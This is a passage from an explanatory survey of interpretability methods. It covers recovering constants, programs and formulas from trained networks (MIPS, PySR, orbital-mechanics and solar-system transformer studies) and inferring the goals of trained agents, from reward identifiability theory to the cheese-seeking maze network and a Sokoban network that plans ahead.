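A direction whose curvature equals 1/γ disappears from the data, so γ must be small enough that 1/γ exceeds every curvature likely to occur. All four values satisfy this. They are also only slightly smaller than the best values according to a simple theory.

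The two-layer networks used the same weights twice, and they passed the averaging test. Five-layer networks with separate weights failed it, at least with the simple correction for scale, because rescaling one layer changes the weights the others should have. The researchers then fitted a step size and a γ for each of the five layers, ten numbers in all, and matched the outputs almost perfectly. This is weaker evidence because it shows that a ten-parameter gradient method can reproduce the network's outputs, but not that the network stores those ten values.

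### Time constants in a gated recurrent network

Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, recovered time constants from a network in which they are much easier to read. Each hidden neuron follows the rule

h(t+1) = λh(t) + input,

with its own λ. The neurons don't mix at this step, so each λ is already an eigenvalue and the analyst needs no fixed point. Other parts of the network multiply signals together before and after the neurons.

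The researchers trained such a network to imitate a linear attention layer with four inputs. They had worked out that this needs at least 14 neurons. Ten must add up information from all earlier positions, which requires λ = 1, and four must hold only the current query, which requires λ = 0. After training, they could delete 86 of the 100 hidden neurons without changing the outputs. Of the remaining 14, ten had λ = 1 and four had λ = 0.

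Zucchet and colleagues consider it almost impossible to recover the exact weights of their construction because the network has so many symmetries. Rescaling a neuron changes the weights into and out of it but not how fast it forgets, so its time constant stays the same. They also report that networks of this type learn the same gradient step as linear attention when trained on the regression task. Of two older recurrent designs they examined, the GRU can't implement attention, and the LSTM can in theory but didn't learn to.

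### Softmax attention and language models

Language models use softmax attention and learn from natural text instead of prompts full of regression problems. In experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, a single softmax head couldn't match a gradient step. Two heads came close, and the method they used was visible in the weights. For small scores z, the softmax weights each example by roughly 1 + z, and the unwanted 1 cancels when one head's output is subtracted from the other's. The step size is then a property of the difference between the heads, not of either head alone. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in nearly all language models, also made the match worse.

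The prompt's format also affects which layers have a step size to recover. The construction needs each input and its target at the same position, but text presents them one after the other. When the researchers separated them, a two-layer network learned to copy each target next to its input in the first layer and take a single gradient step in the second. The first layer therefore has no step size to recover, and an analysis that assumed one step per layer would look for one there by mistake.

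None of this shows that language models learn from a prompt by gradient descent. The researchers trained their networks specifically to learn from examples, while language models pick up the ability as a by-product of predicting text. The order of the examples can also change a language model's answers, but it can't affect a single gradient step on all the examples, because that step is a sum over them.

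Sensitivity to the order of examples rules out the one-step formula for such models, but not every gradient-based method, because taking a separate step for each example makes the result depend on order. Von Oswald and colleagues limit their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems, and expect them to explain only part of how transformers learn from prompts. ICLR Blogposts likewise attributes the main results to the simplified setting of linear functions and linear attention. The step sizes and curvature constants recovered so far all come from small networks trained on synthetic regression, not from language models.

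## Turning a trained network into an explicit program or formula

For the arithmetic and regression networks, people worked out the formula and then read its constants from the network. Several groups have tried to automate both steps, for programs as well as formulas. One approach converts a network's hidden states into symbols that ordinary code can handle. Another, symbolic regression, searches for a short formula that reproduces one part of the network.

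### From hidden states to an automaton

A recurrent network updates its hidden state each time it reads an item of input. A finite automaton works similarly but has a limited set of named states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input. To extract an automaton from a network, the analyst runs the network on many inputs, records the hidden states, groups those that lie close together, and tabulates which group follows which. Giles and colleagues used this approach in 1992, as did Omlin and Giles in 1996.

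A network that reports whether it has read an odd number of 1s so far could end up in a slightly different hidden state after each of the 2,046 strings of one to ten bits. If these states fall into two tight clusters, however, the whole computation fits in a table with four entries. A 0 leaves the network in the same cluster, and a 1 moves it to the other.

Clustering fails if the states spread out evenly, or if two states in the same cluster lead to different clusters on the same input. The table can also become too large to be useful. For a network that keeps a running total, the table needs a separate state for every possible total, while a program needs only one addition.

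### Bits and integer lattices

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) turned a network's states into code with a fully automated method called MIPS. MIPS first looks for the smallest recurrent network that performs a task with perfect accuracy on a test batch, training five networks of each size it tries.

MIPS then simplifies the weights. If the update is linear, the coordinates of the hidden state are arbitrary, as in the learned optimisers, so the stored numbers usually look random. MIPS chooses coordinates in which the hidden numbers affect one another as little as possible, which puts the eigenvalues of the update on the diagonal of its matrix. It also rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. The program MIPS extracted for adding the last five inputs updated five variables with constants such as 190, 472 and 480 before simplification, and afterwards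 it stored the last five inputs and added them.

MIPS then decodes the hidden states. If they form 2ᵇ clusters, it treats them as b bits, tries every way of assigning bit strings to clusters, and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 assignments for two bits and 40,320 for three, but about 2 × 10¹³ for four.

If the states form a regular grid, MIPS treats them as integers. Suppose a single hidden number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are 1.5, 3 and 1.5, whose greatest common divisor is 1.5, so the values are 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2. MIPS can then treat the network as if it stored 1, 2, 4 and 5. A more general version of this calculation handles grids in several dimensions, including those with missing points.

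Finally, MIPS looks for formulas that reproduce the resulting table. It tries linear regression first and, if that fails, tests every formula of up to six symbols. It then inserts the formulas it finds into a Python loop.

The numbers in the finished program still need interpretation, because the starting point of an integer grid is arbitrary. In one task, the network had to track the position of an object pushed by a force x against a constant gravity of 1. The extracted program starts with a = 72 and b = 513 and repeats

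a ← a − x + 1

b ← b − a + x + 71,

using the old value of a in both lines. Its output is b − 513. Substituting v = 72 − a and p = b − 513 turns this into

v ← v + (x − 1)

p ← p + v + (x − 1),

with both variables starting from zero. These are the equations for velocity and position. The numbers 72, 513 and 71 came from the choice of grid and have disappeared. The 1 remains, and it is the gravity.

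### What MIPS could and could not extract

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that transform one or two lists of bits or integers into another list. They had already dropped any task that their recurrent networks could not learn perfectly. MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of the 62. A selection of the tasks shows where it stopped working:

| Kind of task | Solved | Not solved |
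|---|---|---|
| Copying, adding or subtracting integers | 17 tasks, including three simulations of motion | Motion in a magnetic field |
| Adding two numbers digit by digit | Base 2 | Bases 3 to 7 |
| Running total modulo n | n = 3 | n = 4 to 8 |
| Parity of the most recent bits | Last 2, last 3 | Last 4 |
| Running minimum, maximum or majority | None | All 5 |
| Binary division | None | By 3, 5 and 7 |

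More than half of the successes therefore involved only linear arithmetic on integers. None of the solved tasks needed more than seven hidden numbers.

The researchers describe two main kinds of failure. In some networks, noise or nonlinearity distorted the grid slightly, so the table contained a few wrong integers. A person could still see the rule, but the search for an exact formula failed. This happened in a task that subtracted the absolute value of one number from that of another. Other networks, including those trained to compute a majority, seem to store information in continuous quantities, so they have no small set of states to find. The number of assignments may explain why MIPS handled the parity of three bits but not four, although the researchers don't offer this explanation.

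Michaud and colleagues gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024. It received a list of ten inputs and their outputs, and had three attempts to write a program. It solved 30 tasks, including 11 that MIPS didn't, while MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. GPT-4 Turbo had to infer the rule from examples and had no network to examine, so the comparison didn't test interpretability, and its result is now only a historical baseline. Michaud and colleagues say their benchmark can't show that MIPS is better than a language model, because language models can write many kinds of complicated programs that the benchmark doesn't include.

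A program has one clear advantage over the network it came from, which is that one can prove things about it. For binary addition, MIPS extracted the usual method of adding column by column and carrying a 1. The researchers translated this program into Dafny, a language designed for formal proofs, and proved it correct for every pair of ten-bit inputs. The proof applies only to the program, so the claim that the network behaves the same way still depends on tests.

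### Searching for a formula

Many networks process continuous quantities, such as distances, and have no clusters or grids to decode. Analysts can study these networks with symbolic regression, recording the inputs and outputs of one part of the network and searching for a formula that fits them. This method needs only a list of permitted operations, whereas the Fourier transform that revealed the frequencies in arithmetic networks works best when the constants describe waves.

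PySR, the open-source program used in most of this work, starts with populations of random expressions. It repeatedly picks a few, favouring those that are accurate and short, and changes them by replacing a symbol or swapping pieces with another expression. It also adjusts their constants and keeps the most accurate expression found at each length.

The search is feasible only for short formulas with few inputs. Ten symbols can form ten billion strings of length ten. Splitting a network into parts can make the search much smaller. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) give the example of one unknown function applied to the sum of another's outputs. If each function has a million candidates, searching for both at once means considering a trillion pairs, while searching for them separately means considering two million candidates in total. A neural network can supply the intermediate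 values needed for separate searches.

### A force law from the solar system

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) applied this method to the positions of 31 bodies, comprising the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They trained on 30 years of NASA data at half-hour intervals and tested on the following three years.

The model is a graph network, which represents each body as a node and each pair of bodies as an edge. A small neural network, the edge function, takes the separation of two bodies and one trainable number for each, and outputs an interaction. The model adds up the interactions on a body and divides the total by that body's number to predict its acceleration. The interaction corresponds to a force and the trainable number to a mass. The design builds in Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and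 third law (every force has an equal and opposite one), but not how the force depends on mass or distance.

After training, the researchers ran PySR on 500 inputs and outputs of the edge function. Out of more than 100 million expressions, the one with the best score was

F = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³,

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies and r its length. This is Newton's law of gravitation, since **r**/r³ has size 1/r².

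The trained masses differed from the true ones by 9.1% on average. Lemos and colleagues then replaced the edge function with the formula and fitted the masses and G again, which reduced the average error to 1.6%, probably because the formula can't compensate for a wrong mass as a flexible edge function can. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from. The network's orbits drifted from the true ones after several months, but the formula with refitted masses was as accurate over three years as Newton's law with the correct values.

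This is strong evidence that the edge function came close to Newton's law, but weaker evidence that such a method could discover an unknown law, because the researchers had to choose the right architecture. They also trained on randomly rotated copies of the data and used logarithms of distance, and they acknowledge that such prior knowledge was necessary.

### Why the masses share an unknown factor

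Orbits alone can't determine the masses in kilograms. According to the formula, body 2 gives body 1 an acceleration of

a₁ = G M₂ / r².

A mass of 3 with G = 2 gives the same acceleration as a mass of 6 with G = 1. More generally, multiplying every mass by c and dividing G by c leaves every orbit unchanged. The data therefore determine the product of G with each mass, and so the ratios between the masses, but not G or the masses separately.

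The network has the same freedom, because multiplying the edge function's outputs and the trainable masses by the same factor leaves every acceleration unchanged. This resembles the rescaling of a ReLU neuron. Lemos and colleagues removed the freedom by setting the Sun's mass to 1. They recovered a value of G very close to the true one, but only in units based on the Sun's mass.

Some masses are hard to determine even relative to the Sun. A body's mass doesn't appear in its own acceleration, so it can only be inferred from the body's pull on others. Mercury and Venus have no moons, and small moons such as Phoebe and Nereid barely affect other bodies. The mass errors were largest for bodies with little gravitational influence. After refitting, the correlation between log error and log influence was −0.87.

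### Trading accuracy against length

A longer formula can nearly always fit a little better, so a search needs a rule for when to stop. PySR measures length by the number of symbols in a formula and gives each new formula on its list the score

score = ln(previous error / new error) / (new length − previous length).

A formula scores well if it is much more accurate than the next shorter one on the list. Tan and colleagues published such a list for a graph network trained on simulated particles with an inverse-square force. The scores below are calculated from the formulas' errors. The formulas omit overall factors and an added constant, and Δx and Δy are the two components of the separation between particles.

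| Length | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Δx/r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | m₂Δx/r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | m₂(Δx + Δy)/r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

The last formula adds two symbols for almost no gain, so the rule correctly rejects it. But the winner scored only 0.35 against 0.34 for the next shorter formula, although its error was half as large, so it makes sense to look at the whole list instead of only the top entry. Lemos and colleagues similarly describe PySR's output as a set of candidates for further tests.

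The power of r in the winning formula is a property of the force, but the 0.59 reflects the coordinates this network happened to use, because its outputs can be any two independent combinations of the force's components. The formula doesn't include m₁, the mass of the particle the force acts on. This edge function could compute accelerations directly, in which case m₁ cancels.

### Accurate networks without a readable part

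Whether a search finds a formula depends heavily on the network's architecture. Tan and colleagues trained several versions of the graph network on four force laws and searched for formulas for two outputs of each edge function. When the edge function had 100 outputs, the search found the right form in four of the eight cases. With two outputs, matching the number of dimensions in which the particles moved, it succeeded in all eight. It also succeeded in all eight when the researchers gradually removed outputs during training until two remained, although a few of these formulas had a small extra constant or lacked one coordinate. All three versions predicted accelerations about equally well, so good predictions don't show that a network contains a part that computes the force. On the inverse-square force, their average errors were 24.1, 25.3 and 23.8.

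In a more extreme case, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained an ordinary transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). The researchers then trained it further to output the size of the force on a planet and ran PySR on the results for five separate samples of solar systems. They obtained five different laws, including

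F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The second one above adds a distance to the reciprocal of a mass, which makes no physical sense. The same search recovered Newton's law on every sample from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search did not cause these errors.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on rules of thumb that differ from one sample to the next. Their experiment shows that it had no general force law ready to apply to the new task, but doesn't settle how it predicts positions, since Kepler could predict them using ellipses, without forces. Symbolic regression returns a formula whether or not the network has learned a law. If the formula changes with the sample, that is a clear sign that it describes the sample rather than a law.

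### Spurious formulas outside the training range

An incorrect formula can also fit well on the recorded data and fail elsewhere. Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to add pairs of three-digit numbers, and searched for the function it computed. The highest-scoring formula multiplied the second number by an expression containing

1/(x − 70.16),

where x is the first number. At x = 100, the smallest three-digit number, this term is 0.03. At x = 70 it is −6.25. The formula thus predicts that the model makes enormous errors when it adds 70 to something, and none of the recorded examples came near that value.

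The researchers interpret formulas like this as evidence of systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. The simpler explanation is that the search fit a convenient curve to a few irregular mistakes. Plain addition was also among the candidates. Testing the model on two-digit numbers would show which explanation is right.

A formula can also be better than the network outside the training range. Tan and colleagues trained a network on one path of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos with three variables. On later parts of the same path, the network's error was about half that of the formulas extracted from it. On 200 paths with new starting points, the formulas did much better than the network. They still weren't the true equations. The system's constants (10, 28 and 2.7) don't appear in them, partly because the network learned its own coordinates. A linear change of coordinates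 can't explain the whole difference, because it would leave only products of two variables, and the formulas also contain products of three.

### Recovered constants and language-model layers

Tan and colleagues' most precise results come from physics-informed networks, whose training penalises violations of a known differential equation. They trained each network on ten data points and compared the constants in the extracted formulas with the true ones:

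| System | Constant | True value | From the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading along a rod | Diffusivity | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| Travelling wave | Speed | 0.670 | 0.670 |
| Damped oscillator | Damping | 2 | 2.000 |
| Damped oscillator | Frequency | 19.90 | 19.63 |

In the first two systems, the network had to learn the constant, and the formula's value was slightly closer to the true value than the network's stored estimates of 0.196 and 0.666. For the oscillator, the researchers had built the constants into the training loss, so this case tests only the extraction. They report the formula of length 13 for all three systems, but an analyst studying an unknown system would not know which length to trust.

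They also replaced whole layers of a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with formulas. Each layer has far too many inputs for a direct search, so they first compressed its inputs to 32 numbers and its outputs to eight. Replacing the four layers that mattered least made the model 9.8% faster and raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by up to three points. In most of the tests, compression alone raised perplexity nearly as much, so the formulas approximated the compressed layers well. But the formulas describe mixtures of thousands of activations, and nobody has said what any of them means.

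### Training networks to be readable

If success depends so much on architecture, another option is to train a network that is easy to take apart. *Weights to Code* (2026) does this with a transformer whose arithmetic happens in small, separate modules, each with a few inputs and one output. PySR finds a formula for each module. The method then works backwards from the output, substituting formulas until only the original input remains, which turns the network into a program.

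Another way is to force most of the weights to zero during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained language models this way, then removed parts until only those needed for a simple task remained. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary, dense models that predicted text about equally well. Removing just the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the rest of the network could not easily do the task without it. Keeping more connections could make a circuit as accurate as desired, but also made it larger. Formulas have the same trade-off between accuracy and length.

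Sparsity also makes individual weights more likely to be interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested weights one at a time in dense models and in sparse models, including one trained on computer code. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models appeared interpretable, far more than in the dense ones. However, one weight can play a different role in each of several circuits.

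These methods produce new networks that people can read, but they don't explain existing ones. The 2025 work on sparse models partly bridges this gap by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, together with linear maps that convert each model's activations into the other's. The pair is trained so that it can still predict text when some layers come from one model and some from the other. An analyst can then study a circuit in the sparse model and test the corresponding change in the dense one.

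## Recovering what a trained agent is aiming at

The extracted programs and formulas describe how a network turns inputs into outputs. When the network is an agent, meaning a system that takes a series of actions, the analyst usually also wants to know what outcome it is aiming for. One approach is to watch the agent and infer which reward would explain its choices. But very different rewards can explain the same choices equally well, so some researchers have looked for the objective inside the network.

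### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves from state to state by taking actions, and each move earns a reward r. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher expected total of discounted rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward from the policy.

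Suppose an agent in room A can leave immediately by a small exit, for a reward of 6. It can also step into corridor B for no reward and leave by a large exit on the next move, for a reward of 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the large exit is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 from room A, so an optimal agent always enters the corridor. An observer who knows the large exit's reward can conclude only that the small exit's reward is less than 9. It could be 8 or −1,000. If the observer doesn't know either reward, a reward of zero for every move also fits, because every policy is then optimal.

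Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call this problem degeneracy. They suggest choosing the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives. This gives a definite answer, but in the example it would tend to make the gap between the two exits larger than the agent's behaviour supports.

Potential shaping produces rewards that look even less alike. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and changes the reward for a move from s to s′ to

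r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

States that end the episode have a potential of zero. With Φ(A) = 4 and Φ(B) = 20, the example becomes:

| Move | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A to small exit | 6 | 0 − 4 | 2 |
| Room A to corridor B | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 4 | 14 |
| Corridor B to large exit | 10 | 0 − 20 | −10 |

The large exit is still better by 3 under the new rewards, although someone reading them would think that the agent likes the corridor and dislikes the large exit. The small exit now gives a total of 2, and the large exit gives 14 + 0.9 × (−10) = 5. In general, each move subtracts the potential that the previous move added, after discounting, so the total for every route changes by the same amount, −Φ(start).

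Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number always preserve the optimal policy. Without more knowledge of the environment, no other change is guaranteed to preserve it. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) compares potential shaping to the gauge transformations of physics, which change a description without changing anything measurable. Rescaling a ReLU neuron is similar, and rewards call for the same caution because a reward of −10 for the large exit depends on an arbitrary choice of potential.

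### What different kinds of data can settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains open in a known environment even with unlimited data. Their results include these:

| Data | What the data cannot settle |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
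| A noisy policy with a known noise level | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between the possible results of one action |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping with equal potential at every starting state, and rewards for moves the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible moves |

A noisy agent reveals more than a perfect one because its mistakes carry information. Boltzmann rationality, a common model, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's value minus that of the best action and β sets how consistent the agent is. With β = 1, the agent in the example takes the small exit 4.7% of the time if it is worth 6 and 26.9% of the time if it is worth 8. The observer can therefore calculate the difference in value between the exits from the frequencies, but only if β is known,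 because doubling every reward and halving β would leave the probabilities unchanged.

Comparisons, in which a person says which of two stretches of behaviour is better, give the most information about the objective. Developers use similar judgements to train reward models for language models. Noise in the answers helps here too, because it shows how much better one option is, whereas perfectly consistent answers would only rank the options.

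Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the analyst only needs an optimal policy for the same environment, but it can matter a great deal in a new one. Suppose opening a door leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. A reward of 4 in each room has the same average as 100 in the first and −92 in the second, so the analyst can't tell these apart from the agent's choices. If someone alters the door so that it always leads to the first room, opening it earns 4 under the first set of rewards and 100 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward inferred from choices may be almost completely unconstrained wherever the environment's behaviour changes. This result requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, not just on the action.

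Cao, Cohen and Szpruch found in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that watching the agent in several environments can narrow the possibilities. If we lengthened the corridor in the example, an agent with the original rewards would still choose the large exit after four steps of delay (worth 6.56) but not after five (worth 5.90). If the corridor itself carries no reward, this switch shows that the small exit is worth between 59% and 66% of the large one.

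### Agents that may be irrational

All of these inferences assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, a function that maps a reward to a policy and contains all of the agent's competence and biases. Any reward is then compatible with any behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy.

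One might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that several useless explanations are about as short as possible:

- a planner that ignores the reward, combined with a reward of zero;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, combined with the trivial reward for doing whatever the agent does;
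- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, combined with the negative of that reward.

Any explanation of a policy as a planner pursuing a reward has to contain enough information to produce the policy, and some explanations add only a few lines of code to it. Every explanation also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which both the planner and the reward are reversed. An agent that heads for the large exit may be trying to reach it and doing well, or trying to avoid it and doing equally badly.

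The proof depends on using a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation of human behaviour would be longer than the useless ones, because a full account of human biases would need so much detail. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help either, since the unknown planner can account for the new behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what counts as rational, and that these can't come from the observations alone.

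Their argument concerns an observer who knows only the policy, but knows it perfectly. An analyst with a network's weights can also examine how the network produces the policy. If the network compares several routes before moving, for instance, a planner that looks only at immediate rewards describes it poorly. The analyst still can't distinguish a planner that maximises a reward from one that minimises its negative, because the two computations are the same. This ambiguity doesn't affect prediction as long as the analyst keeps the planner and the reward together.

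### Targets, plans and values

Inspecting an agent can reveal several things that might be called its goal. A car's navigation system, for comparison, stores a destination, searches for routes, and ranks them by a measure such as travel time. An analyst who found the destination in memory would not know whether the system compares routes, because a simpler device that always pointed towards the destination would store it too. Finding the route search would not show whether the system minimises time or distance, because on many trips the same route is best by both measures.

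Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. If an analyst has found a representation of the target, editing it should change where the agent goes. If the agent has a planning procedure, it should work out later moves before it makes the earlier ones, and disrupting the procedure should spoil those later moves. To show that the agent maximises a value, the analyst has to find a quantity that ranks outcomes or routes and show that changing it changes the agent's choice.

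### A maze network that tracks cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that takes in an image of a maze and chooses the next move. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes towards the top-right corner instead.

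Mini and colleagues first looked for a pattern in the behaviour. They ran the network on about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate at some point, and used three distances to predict which way it would go:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner;
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese.

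The predictions were 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Greater distances made the network less likely to go to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork seemed to matter even after accounting for the number of steps, although the researchers were less sure of this effect. An ideal route planner would ignore that distance, because the agent can't walk through walls. The network may therefore respond partly to how close the cheese looks.

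The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. They looked at the grids and found 11 channels with high activations at the position of the cheese.

To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with activations recorded in a different maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour largely, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese. If position were all that mattered, the second figure would be close to zero.

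A broader test gave a weaker result. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the replacement activations came from mazes with the cheese in a random place, and by 0.88% when they came from mazes with the cheese in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively.

Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, at the position corresponding to a chosen square in the maze. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This didn't always work, and it was harder to steer the agent to squares far from its usual route to the top-right corner.

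They measured success as the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of taking each correct step on the direct path to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares with the cheese removed, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are per-step probabilities, so on a ten-step path, 0.647 gives a 1.3% chance of walking the whole path without a deviation, and 0.695 gives 2.6%. An agent can still reach the square after a wrong step, but the measure doesn't count such recoveries.

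Placing real cheese on the chosen square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also use the cheese's position through parts that the researchers did not find.

In another set of edits, the researchers recorded the layer's activations with and without the cheese and took the difference, the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the vector had encoded how strongly the cheese attracts the agent, adding it would probably have increased the attraction. Subtracting it usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. The vector therefore seems to encode the cheese's location rather than its value to the agent.

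The maze study gives good causal evidence that the network represents a target. Mini and colleagues describe the network as pursuing several goals depending on context, which fits its behaviour at the forks. However, they didn't trace how the later layers turn the position of the cheese into a move, so the study doesn't show that the network plans a route. They also didn't find a quantity that weighs the cheese against the corner.

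### A Sokoban network that plans ahead

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and planning helps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyses a recurrent network that plays Sokoban well. The network learned through model-free reinforcement learning, so it was given neither a planning algorithm nor a model of how moves change the board. There was already some evidence that it planned. Giving it more time to compute, by showing it the first image of a puzzle ten times before it had to move, raised its solve rate by 4.7%.

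The network has three layers of 32 channels, and it runs through them three times for every move. Each channel is a grid that matches the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that 59, which they call path channels, store future moves. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right when the box reaches that square. If the plan is to push a box down twice and then right twice, a "box down" channel is active on the first two squares of the path and a "box right" channel on the next two.

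Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan for two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the later push until the agent has made the earlier one, and the activation then moves to a short-term channel.

The researchers could also see in the weights how the network builds a plan. The layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small tables of weights, called kernels, at every square. Some kernels start a path at each box and each target. Others, called plan extension kernels, lengthen these paths one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. In an idealised corridor where the agent must push a box rightwards across squares 1 to 6, the first round activates squares 1 and 6, the second adds 2 and 5, and the third adds 3 and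 4, which joins the two halves. Separate kernels handle turns, but their weights are smaller, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same extension kernels carry these back along the path and erase its last few steps, which lets another route grow in its place. If two routes for a box remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger route is left.

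### Testing the Sokoban plan

To test whether the network depends on its stored plans, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, while letting them recompute what they could from the latest image. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

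They also edited channels to make the agent take a different move from the one it was about to take, and measured how often this worked:

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move to every square | 99.7% |
| Channels that hold the next move at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels alone | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels alone | 53.2% |
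| Box moves, using a probe from earlier work | 82.5% |
| Agent moves, using a probe from earlier work | 20.7% |

The two highest scores provide the least evidence of planning, because those channels hold only the next move and come just before the output. The path channels are more informative. The channels for the agent's path scored low partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves when it was. The probes from earlier work did worse than direct edits to the channels, probably because the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

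The researchers also tested backtracking. They found cases in which a planned move weakened sharply just after the activation at a neighbouring square became negative, and they forced that activation to be positive. This stopped the planned move from weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels. Negative activations in the short-term channels have other uses, such as suppressing a competing direction, which could explain the lower figure.

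The analysis also suggested a fix for large boards. The network learned on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger ones its plans faded before the two halves met. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let it solve one type of puzzle on a 40 × 40 board. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but an appendix shows the network stuck in a loop with that factor.) This improvement is good evidence that the researchers had identified what limited plan length.

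Together, these tests are strong evidence of a planning procedure. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four other networks of the same design, so the result isn't peculiar to one training run. But they couldn't interpret 21 of the channels or explain when the network switches from one box to another. They also report that a small, apparently irrelevant change to a puzzle can change which plan the network chooses.

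### Whether the Sokoban network maximises a value

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the path channels resemble a value function, an estimate of the future reward from taking an action in a given state. Targets produce positive activations and obstacles produce negative ones. Both spread along paths, and the network selects the path with the strongest activation. On this basis, they describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, as Hubinger and colleagues define the term.

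One of their experiments shows how much this value differs from the training reward. Each step in training reduced the reward by 0.1, so a good estimate of future reward should be lower for longer paths. The researchers built a puzzle with one path of 13 squares and another of 7, and set the network's initial state so that each had two squares left to fill before the target. The network chose the longer path. When they left three squares to fill on the longer path and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter.

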